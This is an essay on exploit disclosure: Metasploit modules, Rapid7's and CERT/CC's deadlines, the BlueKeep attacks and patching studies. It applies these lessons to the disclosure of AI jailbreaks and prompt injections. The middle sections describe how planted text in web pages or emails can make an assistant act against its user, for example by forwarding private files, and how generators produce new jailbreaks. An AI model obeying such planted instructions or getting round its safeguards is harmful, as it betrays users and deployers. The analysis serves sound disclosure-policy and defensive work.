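# Publishing working exploits with vulnerability reports: what Metasploit's practice suggests for jailbreaks and prompt injections

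## What does a ready-to-run exploit add to a vulnerability advisory?

Metasploit is a free, open-source framework for writing and running exploits, which are programs that use a flaw in software to get into the computer running it. The security company Rapid7 owns it, and researchers around the world contribute to it. Organisations hire penetration testers to break into their networks, and the testers use Metasploit to find out what a real intruder could do. Intruders can download it too, but Rapid7 argues that publishing working exploits helps defenders.

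People who find flaws in AI systems now face a similar choice between publishing the text that makes a chatbot misbehave and reporting only that such text exists. How far Metasploit's practice can guide them depends first on what a working exploit adds to a written warning.

### The written warning

CERT/CC, a coordination centre that has handled reports of software flaws since 1988, deliberately defines vulnerabilities broadly. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) defines a vulnerability as any conditions or behaviours that let someone violate a security policy, even one that nobody has spelled out. Rapid7's *Glossary* counts weak passwords as vulnerabilities, alongside programming errors such as buffer overflows, where a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold.

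A publicly known vulnerability usually gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. The CVE Program's *Terminology* describes it as a unique identifier, which lets a vendor, a researcher and a customer be sure they are discussing the same flaw. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the record behind each number must identify at least one affected product and should identify any fixed versions. A flaw should get a number even when no fix exists. But at a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026), Ray Carney of the security company Tenable pointed out that a record establishes that a vulnerability exists, not whether an organisation should deal with it first.

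An advisory is the public notice that describes the vulnerability, the products affected and the remedy. The finder, the vendor or a coordinator such as CERT/CC may publish it. The remedy is usually a patch, meaning an update to the product that removes the flaw, and customers often install it some time after the vendor releases it. Most finders practise coordinated disclosure: they tell the vendor first and the public later, after an embargo during which everyone involved keeps quiet. (Under Rapid7's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure (CVD) Policy* the wait is normally about 60 days.)

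An administrator who reads in an advisory that versions before 4.2 are affected still has to find out which machines run those versions, whether their setup exposes the flaw, and whether last week's patch worked. A proof of concept, which is code or text that shows a flaw is real, helps little with this because its author has no duty to make it easy to use. Traditionally it starts the calculator program on the target machine, which shows that an attacker could start any program.

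### Inside a Metasploit module

An exploit module is a packaged exploit that runs inside a tool such as Metasploit and takes little skill to use. In their guide for module writers, Metasploit's developers explain that a module differs from a proof of concept because other people will run it in the real world. Its author therefore has to consider whether it can avoid crashing the system, whether it generates unnecessary traffic, and whether its input can look more random so that it is harder to detect. The developers treat stealth as usually important, which makes it awkward to present modules purely as a service to defenders. Testers want stealth so that they can imitate real intruders, but an intruder who downloads the module gets the same stealth without having to develop it.

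Part of a module repeats the advisory. Its name gives the vendor, the product and the type of flaw, its references point to the advisory and the CVE number, and it carries a disclosure date. (Metasploit's developers define that date as the day the vulnerability became public. Rapid7's *The Modules Page*, written for users, defines it as the day someone reported the original exploit. Anyone measuring how quickly exploits follow disclosures should check which of the two a given module records.)

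An advisory lists affected versions so that readers know whether to patch. A Metasploit module's target list can also include the technical values, such as a memory address, that make the exploit work on each version. Someone has already worked these out with a debugger, so the module's user doesn't have to.

Every exploit module also has one of seven reliability ranks. Metasploit's developers reserve the top rank, "excellent", for exploits that never crash the service they attack. An "average" exploit is generally unreliable but succeeds at least half the time on common platforms, a "low" one succeeds less than half the time, and a "manual" one may work in 15% of attempts or fewer. The ranks help testers who have a large network to cover and little time, because they cannot rebuild the vulnerable system in a laboratory and study each exploit first. According to the guide, most users never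 read a module's source code. They rely on its rank and description instead.

New modules must carry notes on their stability, reliability and side effects, written in the fixed vocabulary that Metasploit's *Definition of Module Reliability Side Effects and Stability* sets out. The module's author must declare whether it may crash the service or the whole operating system, and whether the crashed system will come back up. Other notes cover files left on disk, traces in the logs, locked user accounts, and light, sound or heat from the hardware. Another marks exploits that may fail on the first attempt. An administrator can use these notes to decide whether to try the module on a live server or only on a copy.

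Metasploit's check function also lets a user find out whether a machine has the flaw before breaking in, or instead of breaking in. Metasploit's developers define "appears" to mean that the check found passive signs of the flaw, such as the version number, and "vulnerable" to mean that it actually took advantage of the bug and obtained hard evidence, such as a file read from the target. Neither kind of check gives the user a shell, the command line from which an intruder would control the machine. A "safe" result doesn't always mean the machine lacks the flaw, because a module also returns it when the check could not find the service at all.

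Metasploit can run a module's check automatically and hold back the exploit if the result is "safe" or "unknown", though the user can override this. Rapid7's *Metasploit Wrap-Up 04/25/2026* (2026) reports that a developer had begun adding the reasoning behind each result to many modules, because users wanted to know why a machine had been flagged as vulnerable. Rapid7's *Vulnerability Scanning with the Metasploit Remote Check Service Beta Release* (2021) describes a scanner that requests only safe checks from Metasploit and cannot deliver an offensive payload. The check may be most of a module's value to an administrator who just wants to know which machines to patch.

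The payload is the code an exploit runs once it gets in. Metasploit stores payloads separately from exploits, and the user picks one to go with the exploit. It might open a shell, or load Meterpreter, a larger program for controlling the machine remotely. One that a contributor added in April 2026 only changes the permissions on a file. According to Metasploit's *How Payloads Work*, many payloads come in two parts, a small "stager" that opens a connection and a "stage" that arrives over it. Because only the stager goes in at first, the starting file for Meterpreter is functionally identical to the one for a plain shell. Some exploits can't use every payload, because they leave room for only a small one or fail if it contains certain characters, and the module's author records such restrictions.

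A module mostly adds completed work to an advisory. Someone has already found the addresses, tested the exploit, documented how it fails and made it work with a range of payloads. This saves a penetration tester and an intruder the same amount of time.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

AI developers train their models to refuse certain requests, and many add safety classifiers, which are separate models that check inputs or outputs and block dangerous ones. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce what these safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of blocked requests. A prompt injection makes an AI system act against its user's wishes through instructions hidden in material the system reads, such as a web page or an email.

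In a jailbreak, the user attacks the developer's safeguards, and anyone harmed by the answer is probably outside the conversation. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. The attacker is an outsider who wrote a web page, and the user may only have asked for a summary of it. The deployer, the organisation that built or runs the product on someone else's model, may also be a victim. Usage of these terms varies. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a copy of a public catalogue of types of software weakness, uses "indirect prompt injection" for attacks through third-party material and lists jailbreaking as a separate concern.

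Some prompt injections are vulnerabilities in the ordinary sense. In April 2026, Metasploit added an exploit module for CVE-2026-27966, a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. Rapid7 labels the flaw a prompt injection, and it lets an attacker run code. Like other vulnerabilities in Metasploit, it has a CVE number and known affected versions (those before 1.8.0), so existing disclosure practices can handle it.

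Jailbreaks fit the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability less well. The definition is based on harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, or on the violation of a security policy, and a chatbot can give dangerous advice without damaging any file or account. The program also advises against counting a way to bypass "inherently imperfect detection" as a vulnerability, unless the detection is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific bug. That guidance does not mention jailbreaks, but a safety classifier seems a fair example of imperfect detection. However, the program forbids deciding whether to assign a CVE number solely on the basis that the technology is AI.

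According to minutes of the CVE Board, which governs the CVE program, a working group had drafted a playbook on when AI flaws should get CVE numbers. The group placed most problems in the applications built on models, and fewer in the models themselves. NVIDIA similarly argues that a model given a jailbreak prompt is applying its parameters as trained, and that the application is at fault for not detecting or limiting hostile queries. This argument suits NVIDIA, which supplies AI models to other companies, and it gives little help to someone who has a prompt that works on the model alone. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, avoid the dispute by using the broader word "flaw", which covers violations of safety policies as well as security ones.

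### The technique as exploit, the request as payload

Metasploit's division between exploit and payload also applies to jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the exploit is the prompting technique that gets past the safeguards, and the payload is the harmful request together with the answer. In a prompt injection, the exploit is the technique that gets the system to obey planted text, and the payload is the instruction in that text, such as an order to forward the user's private files.

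A researcher can therefore demonstrate a technique with a harmless request, just as a proof-of-concept exploit opens the calculator program. This is easy for a prompt injection, because the planted text can tell the assistant to print an agreed nonsense word, which leaks no data. It is harder for a jailbreak, because the answer must be of no use to anyone, yet the request must be one that the safeguards normally block. Otherwise the demonstration proves nothing. A developer could add a rule that the model must never discuss some invented substance, then test whether the technique gets the model to discuss it. But safeguards around real dangers may be stronger than those around an invented one, so success on the dummy request does not establish that the technique would work on a dangerous one.

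Putting a harmless request in a published prompt also protects the public less than a Metasploit check does. Rapid7's scanner cannot deliver an offensive payload because Rapid7 left that function out, but anyone who reads the prompt can replace the harmless request with a harmful one. To provide the equivalent of the scanner, somebody would have to keep the prompt private, run the test for other people and share only the result.

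The parallel with software also fails in other ways, most obviously because a prompt is text. Using it doesn't require a compiler (the program that turns source code into something a computer can run) or a memory address for the right version of the target. Turning a software proof of concept into an exploit module takes a skilled person real work. A jailbreak needs hardly any such work, because the text that shows a developer the flaw is real is usually the same text an attacker would paste.

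Developers still need to know a model's version to fix a flaw. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting flaws and consulted 49 experts. The developers among them said they need the version along with the model's name, the user's location and how the user reached the model. Anthropic's Claude, for instance, is available on a website, through a programming interface and inside other companies' products. Most of the reporting systems asked only for the model's name, or left the rest to an open text box. A report without these details can therefore give attackers a prompt to try but leave developers without the information they need to stop it.

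Results also vary from run to run. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. Jailbreaks differ from software exploits only in degree here, since Metasploit has a rank for exploits that succeed less than half the time. The consequences of failure differ more. A failed software exploit may crash the server and alert its owner, while a failed jailbreak breaks nothing, although the developer may notice and close the account. If a prompt works one time in twenty and the attempts are independent, twenty tries have about a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰). A developer therefore learns very little from a report that calls a jailbreak "unreliable" without giving a rate.

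Finally, one prompt may work on several vendors' models. Longpre and colleagues call such flaws universal, meaning that they affect many systems at once (a universal jailbreak, by contrast, covers many kinds of request). They found that organisations do not pass reports on by default, so the finder has to write to every developer separately. Software flaws can also affect several vendors' products, but often because the products share code. The CVE Program then gives the flaw a single number, and the vendors can all use the same repair to the shared code.

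CERT/CC had no obvious vendor to warn before it published a notice that all classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's parameters step by step to reduce its errors, are open to inputs designed to make them misclassify. The method's inventors could not repair other people's products, and there was no list of the products that used it. CERT/CC concluded that the usual arrangement, in which the vendor is best placed to fix the problem, may not suit some AI flaws. A prompt that works on every developer's models raises a similar problem, because publishing it after only one developer has blocked it exposes the other developers' users.

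### Six levels of release

CERT/CC's *Why Coordinate* divides the decision about disclosing any flaw into how much to release, to whom and when. CERT/CC's *Public Awareness* addresses how much to release, contrasting publishing everything, including proof-of-concept code, with giving only a brief description. AI flaws can be disclosed at more levels of detail than these two. The table lists these levels from least to most revealing, with invented examples.

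| Level | What the reader gets | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Notice | The fact that a flaw exists | "We have reported a safeguard flaw in Assistant X to its developer." |
| 2. Class | The general type of flaw | "It is a prompt injection that arrives through shared documents." |
| 3. Redacted transcript | A record of the attack without the parts that matter | The log shows a refusal and later an answer, with the attacking text and the answer blacked out. |
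| 4. Harmless test | A way to find out whether a system has the flaw | The assistant prints a nonsense word if it is vulnerable. |
| 5. Working artifact | The prompt, transcript, dataset or script that reproduces the flaw | A file holds the complete prompt, ready to paste. |
| 6. Generator | A program that produces new attacks | The program keeps writing and trying prompts until one succeeds. |

A finder can give different audiences different levels of detail. The developer can get the working exploit on the first day while the public gets only a notice, and the right combination depends on the kind of flaw.

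An ordinary advisory sits at the first two levels. Even a bare notice carries some risk because it tells other people where to look. CERT/CC warns that announcing a problem without offering a course of action can give attackers the advantage until a remedy arrives. A redacted transcript adds some evidence, but outsiders have to take it on trust because they cannot repeat what it shows. The parts left in can also reveal roughly what was removed.

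The harmless test is the level most likely to mislead, because the name covers two different things. Someone can run the test as a service and keep the prompt private, so that the public learns only which systems are vulnerable, much as with Rapid7's scanner. But if the finder publishes the prompt with a harmless request inside it, an attacker gets nearly everything a working artifact would provide. Metasploit's exploit modules belong at the fifth level, and so do most jailbreak proofs of concept, whatever their authors call them.

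The closest software equivalent of a jailbreak generator is a fuzzer, a program that feeds a product malformed input to see what breaks. Rapid7 lists fuzzers among Metasploit's auxiliary modules, which carry no payload. A fuzzer mostly finds crashes, which a skilled person then has to develop into exploits, whereas a jailbreak generator can produce finished attacks. If a developer blocks one published prompt, the generator can still produce variants that get past the block, and its users can also use it against models built after its release.

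## When does Metasploit's owner release exploit code, and why?

Rapid7 publishes working exploits on principle, but it has no written timetable for releasing them. Its disclosure policy sets deadlines for announcing flaws that its own staff discover. A Metasploit module may come out on the day of such an announcement, or months after another company has announced and patched a flaw that Rapid7 had no part in finding. Rapid7's reasons for publishing fit some of these cases better than others.

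### From a personal website to a company product

Before Metasploit existed, people who found software flaws were arguing about full disclosure, the practice of publishing everything about a flaw, often with a working exploit. Its supporters thought that vendors ignored private reports. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still warns that, without a responsible route to disclosure, people who find flaws often feel they must go public to force the vendor to act. Opponents objected that intruders would read the same posts and could use them before customers had a patch.

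The security researcher H. D. Moore started Metasploit in 2003. In Rapid7's *Metasploit Rising* (2009), Moore recalled that he wanted to get security information to the professionals who needed it most. He began with a personal website, then ran the project with a small group of friends in their evenings and lunch hours. By 2009 contributions were arriving faster than they could process them, and the last stable release was almost a year old.

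Rapid7 announced on 21 October 2009 that it had bought Metasploit. It did not disclose the price (Leffall, 2009, *Rapid7 Acquires Open Source Metasploit Security Project*). Moore became Rapid7's chief security officer, and the company committed to keeping Metasploit open source. Moore expected his team's research to improve NeXpose, which Rapid7 was already selling to help organisations find their vulnerabilities. Rapid7 therefore benefits commercially if defenders believe they need exploits, which is a reason to examine its arguments closely but not to dismiss them.

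### The case for publishing

Rapid7 argues that publishing exploits gives everyone capabilities that criminals would otherwise have mostly to themselves. Defenders can then decide which flaws to fix first, develop ways to detect and block attacks, and test whether their existing security measures would stop them.

Deciding what to fix first has become harder. Cyber Daily reported in August 2026 that, by Rapid7's count, disclosures of high-severity flaws had doubled in a year, from 4,268 to 8,539, partly because AI models now find bugs. The number of flaws with confirmed exploitation fell slightly, to 40. Even if all 40 were high-severity, that is fewer than one in 200. A working exploit is good evidence that attackers can use a flaw, which helps an administrator with thousands of patches waiting decide which to install first. But the low rate of exploitation is also a reason not to publish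 exploits. Attackers may use so few flaws because many of them have trouble turning a bug into an exploit, and a Metasploit module removes that obstacle.

Rapid7 also distrusts vendors' motives, because a vendor whose product has put its customers at risk often acts to protect its own business and reputation. This is a good reason to set a public deadline, but not obviously a reason to publish an exploit, because an advisory that explains how to limit the damage would also embarrass a slow vendor. Rapid7's *Cooperative Disclosure* (2013) credited public modules with a "nearly magical effect" on the speed of patching, but gave no figures.

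The argument that criminals already have an exploit is strongest when somebody has caught them using the flaw. It is weaker when Rapid7's researchers found the flaw and wrote the exploit themselves, because they usually can't know whether any criminal has done the same. The case for publishing then depends on a prediction that a criminal soon will.

### Deadlines for different kinds of flaw

Under its default policy, Rapid7 first tells the organisation best placed to fix the flaw, which is usually the vendor. It tells CERT/CC after 15 days and the public after 60. The public announcement includes enough technical detail to demonstrate the flaw, along with Rapid7's opinion of the risk and advice on mitigation. Rapid7 may give another 30 days to a vendor making a steady, good-faith effort. If the vendor releases a fix sooner, Rapid7 aims to publish the details within 24 hours.

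Several kinds of flaw have their own rules.

| Kind of flaw | When Rapid7 publishes details | What else changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploited in the wild (attackers already use it) | About 72 hours after discovery, with or without a fix | If Rapid7 found the flaw in an organisation's own systems, it tries to warn those directly affected first |
| Patch bypass (the vendor's fix did not work) | At once, or up to 45 days after telling CERT/CC | CERT/CC and the vendor hear at the same time, and the bypass gets its own CVE number |
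| Cloud or hosted (only the vendor needs to act) | Possibly never, if the vendor fixes it within 60 days | Rapid7 reserves no CVE number |
| Kinetic (a direct danger to health or safety) | 30 days after the fix, or after up to 180 days if no fix appears | Government agencies may help to distribute the fix |
| Low impact | Possibly never | Rapid7 does not involve CERT/CC |
| No responsible organisation | 45 days after telling CERT/CC, or on a date agreed with it | The rule covers abandoned products and vendors that do not reply |

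If a flaw belongs to more than one of these categories, Rapid7 uses the shorter deadline. For instance, Rapid7 would normally apply the long kinetic timetable to a flaw in a hospital device, but would aim to publish within days if attackers began using it.

Rapid7 introduced the categories in December 2022 because it kept making exceptions to its single timetable. The employee who announced the change could trace every exception to at least one of the situations now on the list.

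Most of the differences depend on whether attackers already know about the flaw and whether customers can do anything about it. Once attackers are using a flaw, waiting 60 days to announce it mainly keeps their targets ignorant. With a hosted service, such as most chatbots, the vendor repairs its own servers and customers have nothing to install, so a late announcement often helps nobody. Rapid7 makes an exception when customers could learn something useful, such as how to find signs of a past intrusion in their logs. Kinetic flaws affect products such as medical equipment and vehicle safety systems, and Rapid7 wants patches to reach these before it discusses the technical details.

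CERT/CC discloses a vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. It may publish sooner if attackers are using the flaw, or later if the fix requires changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system. CERT/CC says it doesn't set the deadline at 30 or 15 days because 45 is already tough for a large organisation and a shorter deadline wouldn't realistically help.

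For flaws that Rapid7 reports, CERT/CC's 45-day deadline usually ends on the same day as Rapid7's 60-day one, because CERT/CC first hears of the flaw on day 15. A vendor that never replies therefore gets about as long as one that does. VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives vendors 120 days with no extensions, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw. None of the three organisations derives its default from data on how long patches take, so it seems best to treat these numbers as conventions.

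### A quarrel over the day of the fix

Rapid7's 24-hour rule caused a public dispute in March 2024. The month before, its researchers had found two flaws in TeamCity, a server that companies use to build and test software. The worse one let an outsider take complete control of the server without logging in. TechTarget's *JetBrains, Rapid7 clash over vulnerability disclosure policies* reports that JetBrains, which makes TeamCity, proposed releasing the patches privately before disclosing the flaws. Rapid7 refused because it believes silent patching puts customers at risk.

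JetBrains then stopped coordinating with Rapid7. Rapid7 complained in *CVE-2024-27198 and CVE-2024-27199* (2024) that JetBrains had released the fixed version without notifying it, and explained in detail how to exploit both flaws. These instructions appeared about five hours after the fix, according to JetBrains' *Preventing Exploits*. Many customers had patched by then, but many had not.

JetBrains (2024) denied ever meaning to hide the flaws. It wanted to wait between releasing the fix and publishing the full details, as it had in earlier disclosures, so that customers could upgrade first.

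Each side had a point. Once a fix is out, a skilled attacker can find what the vendor changed by comparing the new version with the old one, so secrecy doesn't last long. But following published instructions takes much less skill and time. JetBrains had also published an advisory urging customers to upgrade, so customers didn't need Rapid7's exploit steps to know the matter was urgent. Rapid7 itself waits 30 days after the fix when a flaw is kinetic. It evidently thinks the delay is worth having only when lives are at stake, but a company that takes a week to patch its build server faces the same problem as a hospital that takes a week to patch a pump.

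### When a module appears

The deadlines in Rapid7's policy apply to what it calls vulnerability details. The company describes releasing exploit code as core to its mission, but gives no earliest or latest date for releasing a Metasploit module.

Metasploit's *Acceptance Guidelines*, written for people who contribute modules, describe a fixed window of 90 days between first contact with the vendor and release of the exploit. They attribute this window to Rapid7's policy, whose default is 60 days. A vendor that receives the 30-day extension would get 90 days in total, but the guidelines don't mention an extension, and the 90-day figure may be out of date.

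Metasploit accepts modules from outside contributors even for flaws that have not been patched or disclosed. Rapid7 offers to help with the disclosure but does not insist on it. In 2013 the company illustrated how this help could work with an example in which one of its developers and a contributor, Charlie Eriksen, used a private code repository to prepare a module for a flaw in a program called Graphite. Contributors who work this way can add the module to Metasploit once the disclosure is complete.

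When Rapid7 finds a flaw itself, it tends to publish the module with the advisory. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-2329* (2026) gives the dates for a flaw in Grandstream office phones. Rapid7 first wrote to the vendor on 6 January 2026, got an answer two weeks later, and sent its technical description and exploit code on 22 January. Grandstream had a patch available by 2 February. Rapid7 published the advisory on 18 February, with one module for breaking into a phone and another for collecting passwords from it. Owners therefore had 16 days to patch before the modules came out, although Rapid7's stated aim is to publish within 24 hours of a fix. The two companies spent part of that time arranging a CVE number. Rapid7 evidently relaxes its rule when the vendor cooperates, so the TeamCity episode looks partly like a result of the breakdown in relations.

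Disclosure took longer for a flaw in a Cisco product that controls corporate networks. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-20182* (2026), Rapid7 gave Cisco its exploit code on 9 March 2026. Cisco proposed publishing on 7 May, then asked for another week. Rapid7 agreed, published its advisory on 14 May, 66 days after the report, and added a link to the Metasploit module the next day. In both cases the vendor had the exploit weeks before the public did, and a fix was available before the module.

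Many modules target flaws that are already public, so there is no embargo to observe. For example, Rapid7's *Metasploit Wrap-Up 02/13/2026* (2026) announced an exploit module by a Rapid7 researcher for two SolarWinds help-desk flaws that already had CVE numbers. The Langflow prompt-injection module is another case. The release date of such a module depends mostly on when somebody writes it and when Metasploit's developers think it is good enough.

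Metasploit's developers turn away some attacks regardless of the date. They want modules for web applications only if the application is popular and widely deployed. For example, they would not welcome an attack that exposes private Facebook profiles, because only one copy of Facebook is in use. A penetration tester at another company has no Facebook server to test, so the module would help hardly anyone except intruders.

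### BlueKeep

The best-documented case of criminals reusing a Metasploit module involved BlueKeep (CVE-2019-0708), a flaw in the Windows service that lets people operate a computer remotely. Microsoft released fixes on 14 May 2019, including, unusually, for Windows XP and Windows 2003, which it no longer supported. In *Prevent a worm by updating Remote Desktop Services (CVE-2019-0708)* (2019), Microsoft warned that the flaw was "wormable". An attacker needed no password and no action by the user, so malicious software could spread from one machine to the next by itself, as WannaCry had in 2017. Microsoft had seen no attacks yet but thought it highly likely that somebody would write an exploit.

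By the end of the month Microsoft was confident that an exploit existed, and its *A reminder to update your systems to prevent a worm* (2019) cited reports that nearly one million machines connected directly to the internet were still vulnerable. On 5 June, *Expert developed a MetaSploit module for the BlueKeep flaw* (Paganini, 2019) reported that a researcher known as zerosum0x0 had built a working module. The Metasploit team received proof-of-concept code from him "earlier this summer", according to Rapid7's *Initial exploit PR for BlueKeep* (2019), and spent the time until September testing and extending it. Rapid7 did not present this interval as a delay to give people time to patch.

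Rapid7 released the BlueKeep module on 6 September, 115 days after the fix, as a pull request, a proposed addition to Metasploit's code that anyone could already read and download. *Initial Metasploit Exploit Module for BlueKeep (CVE-2019-0708)* (2019) gives Rapid7's usual reason, with particular concern for defenders who rely on free tools. It also gives the practical reason that the developers wanted volunteers to test the exploit on more kinds of machine and make it more reliable.

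By default, the module only identified the version of Windows and whether the machine was probably vulnerable. To exploit a vulnerable machine, the user had to enter its details by hand, including how its memory was laid out, and a wrong entry would crash the machine. Rapid7 listed automatic targeting among the features it hoped the community would help to add, which suggests that leaving it out was not a deliberate safeguard. The omission probably still made the module harder to turn into a worm, since a worm has to choose its settings without a person's help.

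Rapid7 also advised defenders that network monitoring able to recognise Metasploit's existing BlueKeep scanner would almost certainly recognise the exploit, but that a security product that cut the connection halfway through an attack would probably crash the machine it was protecting. At the time, a Rapid7 partner still counted just over a million exposed machines. That figure and Microsoft's from May may come from different methods, but a great many owners had evidently not patched after almost four months. Under Rapid7's later 30-day rule for kinetic flaws, the period would have ended in June.

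Attacks with the module followed that autumn. On 2 November the researcher Kevin Beaumont reported that his honeypots, decoy machines set up to attract intruders, were crashing. SecurityWeek dated the first crash to 23 October, 47 days after the module's release. Kryptos Logic's *BlueKeep (CVE 2019-0708) exploitation spotted in the wild* (2019) matched code left in a crashed machine's memory to the code in Metasploit's module. The payload was a coin miner, a program that uses the victim's computer to earn cryptocurrency for the attacker. Kryptos Logic thought a "low-level actor" had probably scanned the internet and used standard penetration-testing tools on whatever was vulnerable.

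Microsoft's *The new CVE-2019-0708 RDP exploit attacks explained* (2019) confirmed that the attackers had used the module. In Microsoft's data, crashes of the remote desktop service rose from 10 to 100 a day from 6 September, the day the module came out. Microsoft thought the module was the likely cause, though crash counts don't show whether the crashes came from intruders or from administrators testing their own machines.

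This case gives some support to both sides of the argument about publishing. Microsoft had a working detection for the module by early September, well before the attacks on the honeypots, and that detection supplied some of the evidence for the investigation. This is the defensive benefit that Rapid7 promises. The feared worm did not appear, and when Microsoft published its findings on 7 November, it knew of no verified attacks that delivered anything worse than coin miners.

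But this case counts against the claim that criminals have these capabilities anyway. Somebody probably had an exploit in May, but Trend Micro's *Metasploit Publishes Working BlueKeep Exploit* noted that most of the earlier working exploits were either private or "defanged", with the dangerous part removed. The coin miners used Metasploit's exploit and apparently had to wait for it, though they might eventually have obtained one elsewhere. Microsoft traced them to a mining campaign in September that used the same control server, and concluded that the same people had probably run both and had since added BlueKeep to their methods.

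The BlueKeep module's crashes had limited its use to attackers, because a crashed machine can't mine cryptocurrency. After the attacks, Trend Micro's *BlueKeep Exploit Will Get an Update Following Recent Attacks* reported plans to fix the crashes. A more stable module would be safer for penetration testers to run on clients' servers, but it would also fail less often for attackers.

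## Did releasing exploit code make software get patched faster?

Rapid7 claimed in 2013 that public exploit modules have a near-magical effect on patching. This could mean that vendors write patches sooner once a flaw is public, that they write them sooner once a working exploit is public, or that their customers install patches sooner because an exploit is circulating. People on both sides of the argument tend to use evidence for one of these effects as if it settled the other two.

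The evidence for the first effect is fairly good, though old. The second is probably real in some cases, but direct measurements are hard to find. For the third, the largest data set points slightly the other way, but it compares early exploits with late ones, so it can't show what customers would have done if nobody had released an exploit.

### Disclosure and the vendor

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security website, to see how disclosure affected the time vendors took to release a patch. They found that disclosure made a vendor that hadn't yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. For example, if the chance were 1% a day while the flaw was secret, the vendor would take 100 days on average. At 2.5% a day, it would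 take 40.

Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source vendors were faster than closed-source ones. Vendors were slower when the disclosure didn't come from CERT/CC, perhaps because they took CERT/CC more seriously than other sources or because CERT/CC chose to announce the flaws that mattered most. Arora and colleagues use "disclosure" to mean publishing information about a flaw, with or without an exploit, so their result is a good argument for advisories and deadlines but not for Metasploit modules.

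The study's data are public, and Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) re-analysed a set covering 2001 to 2003. In the raw figures, vendors took longer to patch publicly known flaws, the opposite of the original finding. The post sensibly attributes this to finders, who tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and to vendors, who fix dangerous flaws first. It adjusts for this with a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard way to estimate how different factors affect the chance of a patch at each moment. It concludes that patches took about 35% longer after private disclosure (around 90% longer for minor flaws and 13% for severe ones). An updated model gave 63%.

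This looks like support for Arora and colleagues, but it seems to rest on a misreading of the post's model. When the event is a patch, a positive coefficient means patches arrive sooner. The model has positive coefficients for severity and for open-source software, which fits the original finding that vendors patched those flaws faster. The coefficient for private disclosure is also positive, so unless the post describes that variable the wrong way round, its averages imply that private disclosure led to *faster* patches.

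The estimate also changes a lot from year to year. The coefficients imply that, at average severity, a privately disclosed flaw was 2.8 times as likely as a public one to get a patch at any moment in 2001, 1.4 times as likely in 2002, and only 0.7 times as likely in 2003. The model fits poorly, and the post itself calls the last part of its calculation hand waving. Arora and colleagues checked their result against a second data set, so their finding deserves more weight. But relying on the exact figure of two and a half would be unwise, especially for software companies more than twenty years later.

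Vendors now usually have a patch before the public hears of the flaw. *X.js* (2026) collects flaws in packages for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and compares the dates of their patches and advisories. The share of advisories with no recorded patch fell from 44% in 2021 to 6% in 2026. In 2026, 90% of the patches came out in the 30 days before the advisory. In every year, at most 17% of the dated patches came out after the advisory.

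Tran, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Pocevolve*, found the same order in a wider sample of 26,803 flaws. Developers had committed a fix before disclosure in 97.1% of cases, with a median gap of 18 days. (This percentage is flattering to vendors, because the sample includes only flaws whose CVE record links to a patch on the code-sharing site GitHub. A flaw that nobody ever fixed could not get in.)

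An advisory can't have caused a patch that already existed when it came out, but the prospect of the advisory may have. A vendor that expects CERT/CC to publish on day 45 has a reason to finish by day 44, and the records will then show a patch that came before disclosure. The recent figures are therefore compatible with Arora and colleagues' result. They suggest that vendors have learned to expect disclosure, and that finders have less need to publish before a patch exists.

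Reporting a flaw privately doesn't guarantee a quick fix. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) examined flaws that the Zero Day Initiative, a coordinator, had reported to vendors. Before the AI programme Mosk studied began, a group of 13 large US organisations that includes Apple, Google and Microsoft fixed only 28% of their flaws within 90 days, while other vendors fixed 35%.

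### Exploit code and the vendor

Most exploit code comes out too late to affect when the vendor writes the patch. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 6* tracks 473 flaws from 2019 that attackers went on to use. Only 24.1% of the exploit code for these flaws came out before the patch.

To answer this for the remaining quarter, somebody would have to compare how quickly vendors patched flaws that had public exploits with how quickly they patched similar flaws that didn't. The next report in the series, Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 7*, dismisses the idea that early exploit code leads to quicker patch releases, but its evidence concerns how quickly customers installed patches, which can be slow even when the vendor releases them quickly.

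Public exploits may hurry vendors, since vendors move faster in an emergency. Mosk cites a median of nine days, and a mean of 34, between the detection of an attack on an undisclosed flaw and the release of a patch. By contrast, vendors fixed only a small share of privately reported flaws within 90 days. The two groups contain different flaws, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of urgency, but it does suggest that many vendors could go faster if they had to.

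A public exploit could create the same urgency, but mostly because it creates the same danger. A private exploit is enough to convince the vendor that the flaw is real and to test its fix. Rapid7 gave Grandstream and Cisco working exploits weeks before anyone else saw them. Publication adds customers' anger and the risk of attacks, and customers bear that risk until the patch is ready.

### Exploit code and the customer

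Kenna Security, which sells software that helps organisations decide which flaws to fix first, commissioned both *Prioritization to Prediction* reports and supplied data for them. The Cyentia Institute, a research firm, did the analysis. It found in volume 6 that attacks on a flaw came 47 days earlier on average if exploit code had preceded the patch. The report put forward three hypotheses:

1. Early exploit code leads customers to fix the flaw sooner, which helps defenders.
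2. It leads defenders to detect attacks sooner, so the attacks only seem to start earlier.
3. It lets attackers start sooner.

For volume 7, the analysts tested these on a much larger sample of almost 60,000 flaws published from 2017 to 2020. Nearly 500 organisations provided records of which flaws their vulnerability scanners had found on 13 million machines and other assets, and when they had fixed them. The security company Fortinet supplied some of the data on attacks. Exploit code existed for 6.5% of the flaws, and attackers had exploited 3.7% of them. Only 1.3% of the flaws fell into both groups.

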